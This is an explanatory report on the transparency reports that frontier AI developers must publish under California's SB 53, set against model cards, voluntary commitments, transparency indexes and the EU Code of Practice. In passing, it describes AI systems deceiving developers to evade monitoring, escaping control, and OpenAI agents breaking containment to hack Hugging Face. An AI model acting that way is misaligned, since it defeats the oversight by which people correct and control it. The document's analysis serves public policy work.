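# Transparency reports for frontier AI models: what the laws require developers to disclose at release

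## What a transparency report is and whom it binds

A transparency report is a public document that the developer of a very large AI model must post on its website when it releases the model or a substantially changed version of it. A typical report gives the release date, the languages the model handles, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and the restrictions on use. The biggest companies must also summarize how they assessed the model for catastrophic risk, what they found, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their own safety policy. A developer can include this information in a "system card" or "model card", the longer document that many companies already publish about a new model.

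California was the first US state to require transparency reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025 (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Its main duties took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, so it makes sense to learn California's definitions first.

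SB 53 is based on the idea that governments do not yet know enough about the risks to write detailed rules, but that waiting for certainty could be dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way out of this dilemma, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and lawmakers use that evidence to decide what to do next. This means that companies also choose what to measure. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis for legislators shortly before the final votes, noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Newsom's administration has since moved away from that approach, recommending in November 2026 that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI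 safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Those recommendations are not law.

### Four documents that are easy to confuse

SB 53 created four kinds of document related to catastrophic risk, only two of which are public. In the table, a "frontier developer" is a company that trains models above a certain size, and a "large frontier developer" also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

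| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Anyone, on the developer's website | Always in place, with a review at least once a year; the developer has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more content from large ones | Anyone, on the developer's website | Before or at the same time as each release |
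| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers; members of the public may also file one | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |

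The framework is a company's standing policy. It explains how the company decides that a capability has become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The transparency report covers one model. If a framework commits a company to testing every new model for help with biological weapons, the report is where a reader can learn whether the company ran that test on a particular model and what it found. The statute requires the report to summarize the assessments the company conducted under its framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can publish a thin report and still comply.

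An incident report comes after something has gone wrong, and it is short: the date, a plain description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Qualifying is hard. The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
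- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

This wording mattered in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the event did not meet the reporting threshold. The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, considers the point unclear, according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026). Both positions are understandable, because a break-in that injures nobody can qualify only if it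 causes catastrophic damage or involves certain kinds of deception, and whether agents "deceived" their developer is debatable.

California's public records law does not cover these reports, so the public will see little of them. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must instead send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information.

The confidential summary covers models that a company uses itself, such as to write code or do research. Large developers file it through the same state portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Within the agency, only staff with a specific need to know may read it. Developers must summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so on a plain reading they have nothing to summarize for a quarter in which they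 made no assessment. But the framework has to explain how the company assesses such risks, and the company has to follow its framework, so a developer that stopped assessing them would break its own published policy.

### Which models and which releases count

SB 53 defines a *foundation model* as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. The chatbots most people know easily meet this definition, but a system that only forecasts the weather would not, however much computing went into it.

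A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) integer or floating-point operations. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, not the speed of the computers.

To *deploy* a frontier model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Offering it through a chat app counts, as does letting people download the weights. Giving outsiders access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model does not count, so a company can bring in independent testers before it has published anything. Internal use does not count either, so a developer could run its most capable model in-house for a year without having to publish a transparency report on it. During that year, the confidential summary would be the state's regular source of information about the risks.

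### What "catastrophic risk" covers

The four summaries that large developers publish concern catastrophic risk only, so this definition decides much of what a reader will find in them. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

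1. give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

Because the harm must come from a single incident, a model that helped to defraud a hundred thousand people in separate cases would not meet the definition, even if the losses added up to several billion dollars. The cyberattack category is also limited to cases where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. On the plain wording, an attack on a power grid falls outside it if a criminal gang closely directs the model through every step, however much damage the attack does. A developer may well assess that danger anyway, but the definition does not require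 it to.

The definition also has three exclusions. It does not cover information the model gives out if anyone could already find it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model, such as a chemistry textbook. It does not cover lawful activity of the federal government, or harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under a separate clause, a fall in the value of shares is not property damage, so an attack that ruined $20 million of equipment and cut the victim's market value by $5 billion would count as $20 million in damage.

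In December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the casualty threshold from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, Lost Coast Outpost reported.

### Working out whether a model crosses the line

The statute gives a number of operations and no method for counting them. A common estimate for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the chunks of text, often shorter than a word, that it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the count includes just the active ones.

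Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

That is 4 percent short of the threshold, so the model is not yet a frontier model. But developers usually go on to fine-tune the model on selected examples and to apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. SB 53 also counts the computing operations used for these steps and for any other material modification the developer makes. If reinforcement learning takes another 10^25 operations, the total is 1.06 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold. Any addition above 4 × 10^24 operations would have been enough.

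When the law was new, few models were this large. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put the number above the threshold at only a few. A fixed number catches more models as developers spend more on training, however. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, concluded that any rule of this kind must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise its threshold over time. (The European Union's line, at 10^25, is ten times lower.)

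California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but only the Legislature can change them. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out the factors it must weigh, including whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it and whether outsiders can check. Outsiders have trouble checking a compute threshold because they can't do the calculation above without knowing or guessing the parameter and token counts.

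### Two tiers of developer

A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has itself used or intends to use enough computing power on it to meet the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. This last condition protects small firms. A start-up that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it for legal work has not used that much computing power itself, so on a plain reading it is not a frontier developer. The law also does not bind companies that rent out computing power. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of such rules, California and New York put obligations only on model developers, whereas an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered compute providers and auditors.

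A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

Two hypothetical companies illustrate the revenue test. Saltmarsh, a start-up, has raised $3 billion from investors but sold only $90 million of services in 2026, while Pinecrest sold $4 billion. In March 2027, each releases a model identical to the one in the calculation above, including the reinforcement learning.

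Saltmarsh has to publish its web address, a way to contact it, and the release facts, intended uses and restrictions. It could fit all this on one page, and it need not disclose whether anyone tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Pinecrest has to publish the same facts plus the four summaries, which cover its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the part outside evaluators played, and the other steps it took under its framework. It must also have a framework and give the state the confidential summaries of internal use. Both companies must report critical safety incidents, and neither may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. The clause on civil penalties, however, names only large frontier developers.

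The same model, with the same dangers, requires very different paperwork depending on who sells it. The split is meant to spare smaller companies, but revenue is a rough way to identify them. The statute describes the upper tier as meant for "well-resourced" developers. Saltmarsh is surely well-resourced with its $3 billion, but that money does not count toward the threshold because it is investment, not revenue.

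If a retailer with $10 billion in annual sales had controlled Saltmarsh throughout 2026, the retailer's sales would have counted and Saltmarsh would have owed the full report. If Saltmarsh's own sales pass $500 million during 2027, it will join the upper tier in January 2028. If both companies had skipped the reinforcement learning, their models would have stayed at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and neither company would have owed a transparency report, even with Pinecrest's $4 billion in sales.

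## Model cards and voluntary promises, 2019 to mid-2025

Companies were already publishing, or had promised to publish, most of what California now requires in a transparency report. The practice of reporting basic facts about a release goes back to a 2019 research proposal. In 2023, companies began to report tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders. They also promised governments that they would keep reporting such information. But in 2025, several companies' reports for major models were late, thin or missing.

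### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained AI model attach a one- or two-page document describing what the model is for and how well it works. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. The paper is usually dated 2019 because it was presented at a conference that January.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" was concerned with models that worked well on average but badly for some people, rather than with catastrophe. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and others later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. Such faults came to light only after the systems were in use. The paper compares this with car crash tests, which began using dummies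 built like a typical woman only after studies had shown that women suffered serious head injuries in side impacts more often than men.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card with nine sections. The first two give basic details of the model and its intended use. The next four cover the factors that might affect its performance, the metrics, the test data and the training data. The last three hold the quantitative analyses, the ethical considerations, and any caveats and recommendations. The quantitative analyses, which matter most, break down the model's results by group, such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of groups. The paper includes two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

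Several of their prompts have close relatives in SB 53:

| Item in California's law | Closest item in the 2019 proposal | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Model date | Close, though the 2019 item is the date of development |
| A way to contact the developer | Where to send questions or comments | Nearly the same |
| Intended uses | Primary intended uses and users | Nearly the same |
| Restrictions on use | Out-of-scope uses; license | Partial, since an out-of-scope use may be only a warning that the model works badly there |
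| Languages and kinds of output | Model type | Loose |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results (large developers) | Ethical considerations | Loose |
| Outside evaluators' involvement (large developers) | None | New |

The "ethical considerations" section did cover possible harms. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists its subheadings as data, human life, mitigations, risks and harms, and use cases. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose what Mitchell and colleagues cared about most, which was whether a model works worse for some groups of people than for others.

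Later model cards kept the intended-use item, although it suits a general-purpose model poorly. It works better for a narrow model such as a smile detector, whose developers can state its use in one line. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) recommends the model for applications that need enhanced reasoning, advanced coding, multimodal understanding or long context. These are abilities more than uses, and they exclude almost no applications.

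Model cards also made allowances for trade secrets from the start. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that developers should not have to reveal proprietary training techniques in the section on model details, and accepted that developers might be unable to describe their training data.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. A system card covers the whole product, including the safeguards around the model, and most of this one was about the harm GPT-4 might do. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, had tried to make the model misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at that. OpenAI also printed answers from an early version beside those from the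 released one, so readers could see some of what the safety work had changed.

Companies later tied such tests to thresholds. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, reported that the company's Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and decided that neither model reached the "High" threshold in biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement.

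Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a threshold works. The company defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards, and sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it builds before the next round of testing will stay under the critical level, so it does not need to run every test on every model.

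The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google released in March 2025 solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones on one cybersecurity benchmark. Google concluded from its cybersecurity tests that the model had reached an alert threshold but not the critical level, and said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. When it released an updated version in May, it repeated only some of these tests and relied on the March results for everything else.

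In the same card, Google wrote that external testers had also tested whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it published only its own results. It added that its internal tests did not include open-ended questions on chemical risks. The external testers did cover chemistry, but Google did not report what they found.

### What companies promised governments

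In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other leading companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art, according to the passage quoted in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Each report was to include "the safety evaluations conducted", significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The companies had to include findings on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

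In October 2023 Google and other companies accepted a G7 code of conduct that calls for public reporting on a system's capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The last item is close to the intended uses and restrictions that California's law requires developers to disclose.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They concern a company's risk management as a whole more than any one release. Signatories agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their safety work, except where this "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would share the more sensitive details with their home governments instead. They also promised to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and other outsiders took part in assessing risk. SB 53's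 item on outside evaluators similarly allows a company that used none to comply by saying so.

None of these promises set a deadline for the report on a new model. The White House wording also left it unclear which models were covered, because "state of the art" could mean the best models of July 2023 or the best at the time of each release. The first reading would cover more and more releases as models improved, while the second would cover only those that took the lead.

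President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required companies to report to the federal government but gave the public no right to see the reports. Unlike the voluntary promises, it had legal force and a fixed threshold. The reporting requirement applied to powerful general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that California later adopted. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their red-teaming.

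President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. After that, public reporting in the United States rested on the companies' own promises.

### The late and missing reports of 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app that day. The launch post, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), called it Google's "most intelligent AI model" and discussed its benchmark scores at length but did not mention safety testing. *Google breaks its promises*, published in the newsletter Transformer, called the launch one of the most irresponsible in recent memory.

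Google had labelled the release "experimental". TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reported on April 3 that the company gave this as its reason for not yet publishing a model card and planned to publish one later. A spokesperson had told Fortune the day before that Google had tested the model before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming".

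The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* is dated April 16, which was 22 days after the launch. In the six-page card, Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) report that Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". The cybersecurity results described above were in the May 9 version, when the model had been available for 45 days.

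Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the April card "meager". He suspected that Google either had not finished its safety testing before the release or had a new policy of withholding results until every user had access. It is hard to tell which. In describing the pre-release testing, the spokesperson mentioned development tests and "assurance evaluations", which look at how the model behaves under Google's content policies, but not dangerous-capability tests. In the May card, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google may have relied on those older results when it released 2.5, but this is a guess, because it did not say when it ran the tests on the new model.

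Nolan and Kahn also asked whether Google had given the model to the British or American government's AI testing institute. Google didn't answer, which they saw as a possible breach of the Seoul promise about outsiders. On August 29, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its international pledges. PauseAI's campaign page, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), quotes one of them, Baroness Kidron: "Voluntary safety promises only work if they're transparent."

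OpenAI had its own lapses. It published the system card for Deep Research, a research agent, weeks after the product. On April 14 it released GPT-4.1 without a card, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quoted a spokesperson saying that none would follow because the model was "not a frontier model". GPT-4.1 scored below OpenAI's reasoning models, including o3, on many benchmarks. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports that, when the company added the model to ChatGPT, it also justified the missing card on the grounds that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting with the model.

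This is a better defense than Google's. If the White House promise covered only models that led the field at release, it did not apply to GPT-4.1 but clearly applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google advertised as leading common benchmarks. If the baseline was instead the state of the field in July 2023, the promise probably covered GPT-4.1 as well. Kahn and Nolan raised a more practical objection. OpenAI had promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than the earlier GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the company's danger thresholds. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed those thresholds.

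The third case was Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released on July 9, 2025, without a model card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not release the results then. The model card is dated August 20, six weeks after the launch. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, so it had never explicitly promised a report on each major release.

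California's definitions leave less room for the labels that Google and OpenAI relied on. Calling a release "experimental" would probably not help a company that offers it to paying subscribers, since the law exempts only access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The law also defines "frontier model" by computing power, not by whether the company sells a better one.

Model cards published on time could also lack detail. Meta's card for Llama 4, another model from April 2025, was about as long and detailed as Google's six-page card and drew similar criticism.

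### Measuring transparency

The longest-running attempt to measure what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. A company gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators on which it has disclosed enough about its flagship model. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or add information.

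| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public sources, searched by the researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that the companies wrote for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | Reports from 7 companies; public sources for the other 6 |

The index's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents the December 2025 edition as the current one.

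The researchers changed their method in both 2024 and 2025, so the sharp rise and subsequent fall in the averages do not simply reflect changes in companies' transparency. In 2024 they asked companies to fill in reports, and much of the 21-point rise came from information that companies disclosed there for the first time, on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 they kept only 9 indicators unchanged, added 55 and made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in vague terms such as "text generation", but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

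The mix of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index in 2025 and averaged about 22. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for a good part of the apparent fall.

Still, some of the decline looks real. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI's fell by 14 points, even though both companies wrote their own reports in both years. Mistral's 37-point fall is harder to interpret because the company submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

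The index also covers far more than SB 53. A third of the indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labor, energy and computing power, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored 3 or less out of 34 on them. A company could publish an excellent account of catastrophic risk and still do badly on the index. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used AI models as judges and a different scale, which gave 45 percent of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. xAI scored about 80 percent on that scale, compared with 14 on the index, though the index score was for an older model.

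Where the index does overlap with SB 53, it found that companies usually disclosed some evaluation of risks but said little about their methods, and that only some let outsiders test a model before release. Companies' documents were also hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in a sample of 100 Hugging Face model cards and the documents for five leading models, including 97 names for usage information alone. Missing methods remain a problem. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), an audit of published test results, compared cases where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing. The outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of the basic details needed to reproduce a result, and the developers supplied none.

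Five of the biggest US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. The same seems true of voluntary reporting in general. By mid-2025, voluntary reporting had given the industry a familiar format, but each company still decided when to publish and how much to include. California's legislators cited inconsistent reporting as a reason for SB 53.

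## The European Code of Practice, July 2025

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires every company that releases a general-purpose AI model in the EU to document it. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks. Most of the documentation goes to the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, and little of it goes to the public. These duties began on August 2, 2025. On July 10, the Commission had published a Code of Practice that turns them into detailed steps.

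### From the Act to the Code

Article 53 of the Act covers all providers of general-purpose models. According to the law firm Kennedys, a provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, inform companies that want to build the model into their own products ("downstream providers"), and publish a summary of the content used for training. It must also have a copyright policy. Annex XI lists what belongs in the technical documentation, and Annex XII lists what belongs in the information for downstream providers. Free and open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless they carry "systemic risk".

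Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk that the most advanced AI capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). For these models, Article 55 also requires developers to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

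The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example exceeds this threshold almost tenfold, even without the reinforcement learning. Article 55 has no revenue test, so both Saltmarsh and Pinecrest would have these duties if they sold the model in Europe.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. The Commission has confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, although, according to the Code, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signatories mainly gain predictability, because the Commission has promised to focus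 its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

### Who signed, and what happens to those who did not

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed, but Meta declined. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. CCIA Europe, a trade group that represents Meta, Google and other large technology companies, had called the Code's burden "disproportionate", according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*.

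The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatories, down from 28 on an earlier Commission list. None of the companies that dropped off is a major model developer. Alibaba and DeepSeek are on neither list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

Meta is in the same position for all three subjects. The Act still binds it, and it must show the AI Office by other adequate means that it complies. The "Model Report" described below exists only in the Code, so a company that hasn't signed has not promised to send one at each release, although the AI Office can ask it for much of the same information.

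### The Model Documentation Form

The transparency chapter includes a form that any provider can fill in to meet its documentation duties. The *Model Documentation Form* specifies who may see each item:

| Item | AI Office, on request | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the provider and model, release dates, any earlier model it builds on | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, in about 20 words; types of input and output | Yes | Yes |
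| Acceptable use policy; intended or restricted uses; suitable kinds of AI system | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion |
| Training process and the reasons for the main design choices | Yes | No |
| Types of training data, its general sources, and how the developer processed it | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of training data, how the developer obtained it, and checks for illegal content and bias | Yes | No |
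| Computing power and energy used for training | Yes | No |
| Hardware, software and other technical means needed to use the model | No | Yes |

Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), providers should give downstream companies the documentation items meant for them without being asked. If those companies need more information to understand the model or comply with the AI Act, the provider should normally answer within 14 days. The AI Office must request the items meant for it, state a legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. National authorities can obtain information through the AI Office, but some of it is less precise, such as training compute rounded to the nearest power of ten.

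The form gives the AI Office the model's parameter count, the amount of training data, and the developer's own figure for computing power, with the method used to calculate it. Outsiders usually lack these details when they try to check a model against a compute threshold. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, the Office could roughly check the developer's figure with the formula given earlier.

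The only thing signatories have to publish from the form is contact details for requesting the information. The chapter encourages them to consider publishing the rest. But California requires developers to publish several of the basic items, such as the release date and the intended uses.

### The Safety and Security Model Report

The form contains almost nothing about dangerous capabilities. Signatories cover those in the Model Report, which they must prepare for each model with systemic risk. Commitment 7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the report's contents. Before release, a signatory identifies the risks, analyzes them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The report documents these steps.

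Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples that include major accidents and damage to democratic processes.

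*Description and behavior.* The report describes the model's design, capabilities and tendencies, how the developer trained it, and how it differs from the developer's other models. It also covers how the developer wants the model to behave, including which principles take priority and which topics it should refuse to discuss. The developer must supply the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything, and describe the model's uses, including any use in building or overseeing other models. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not specify what a company has to reveal about such internal use.

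*Reasons for proceeding.* The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. It must also explain how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it, and list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. For example, suppose a developer argues that its model is safe to release because the model cannot reliably plan laboratory work. The developer might then list access to specialized biology software as one such condition. This is more demanding than summarizing test results, because the company has to commit in advance to what would change its conclusion.

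*Risk identification, analysis and mitigation.* This is the longest part. The company gives its risk estimates and all evaluation results that help to explain the risks. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full ability. For each evaluation, it explains the tasks, the scoring and how testers tried to draw out that ability. It also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. These can help the AI Office tell whether a model that scored 20 percent on a hacking test lacked skill, refused to try, or was hampered by test software that kept crashing. Because the samples are random, the company cannot send only the examples that suit it.

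The same part covers the safeguards, their known weaknesses, and the kinds of attackers the company aims to protect the model from. It also requires a general account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ.

*External reports.* Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no riskier than an older one, under criteria explained below. The second is for a company that searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone suitable. That company must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that does use external evaluators must explain its choice of evaluators and attach their available reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. Google left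 the results of external tests out of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. Under the Code, a written report on those tests would normally have gone to the AI Office.

*Changes in the risk landscape.* Finally, the company tells the AI Office about developments with consequences beyond this one model, such as a much more efficient architecture or a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) that has become harder for people to read. The latter matters because developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought.

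Small firms and "small mid-caps" may give less detail. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a 2026 amendment to the Act defines small mid-caps as firms that exceed the usual small-business limits but have fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. Saltmarsh, with $90 million in sales, could qualify, but it would still have to explain why its model is safe enough to release.

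### Deadlines, delays and updates

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it releases the model in the EU. It may redact only what national security law requires it to. The signatory doesn't have to wait for the Office to read or approve the report before releasing the model.

The company can also submit the report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must then send an interim version on time, with its reasons for proceeding and any changes in the risk landscape. The evidence could follow up to three weeks later, a delay about as long as the one before Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company must still finish its risk assessment before release, so the extra time is for preparing the report.

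After release, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model being acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- one of the conditions that the company listed in advance has come about;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, such as through further training or because it can now spend more computing power on each answer;
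- people are using the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different products;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new evidence or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

So an update can be due even if the developer hasn't changed the model, but a minor fix that leaves the safety case intact doesn't require one. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the developer must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". The AI Office should get access to the updated report within five business days of the developer's final approval, with a log of what changed and why. The 15-day delay is also available for updates.

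A company must also send an updated report every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies in both California and the EU, says the company will skip the update if capabilities "have not materially changed". This is looser than the Code's exemption, which omits "materially" and also requires the model's tendencies and access to tools to be unchanged.

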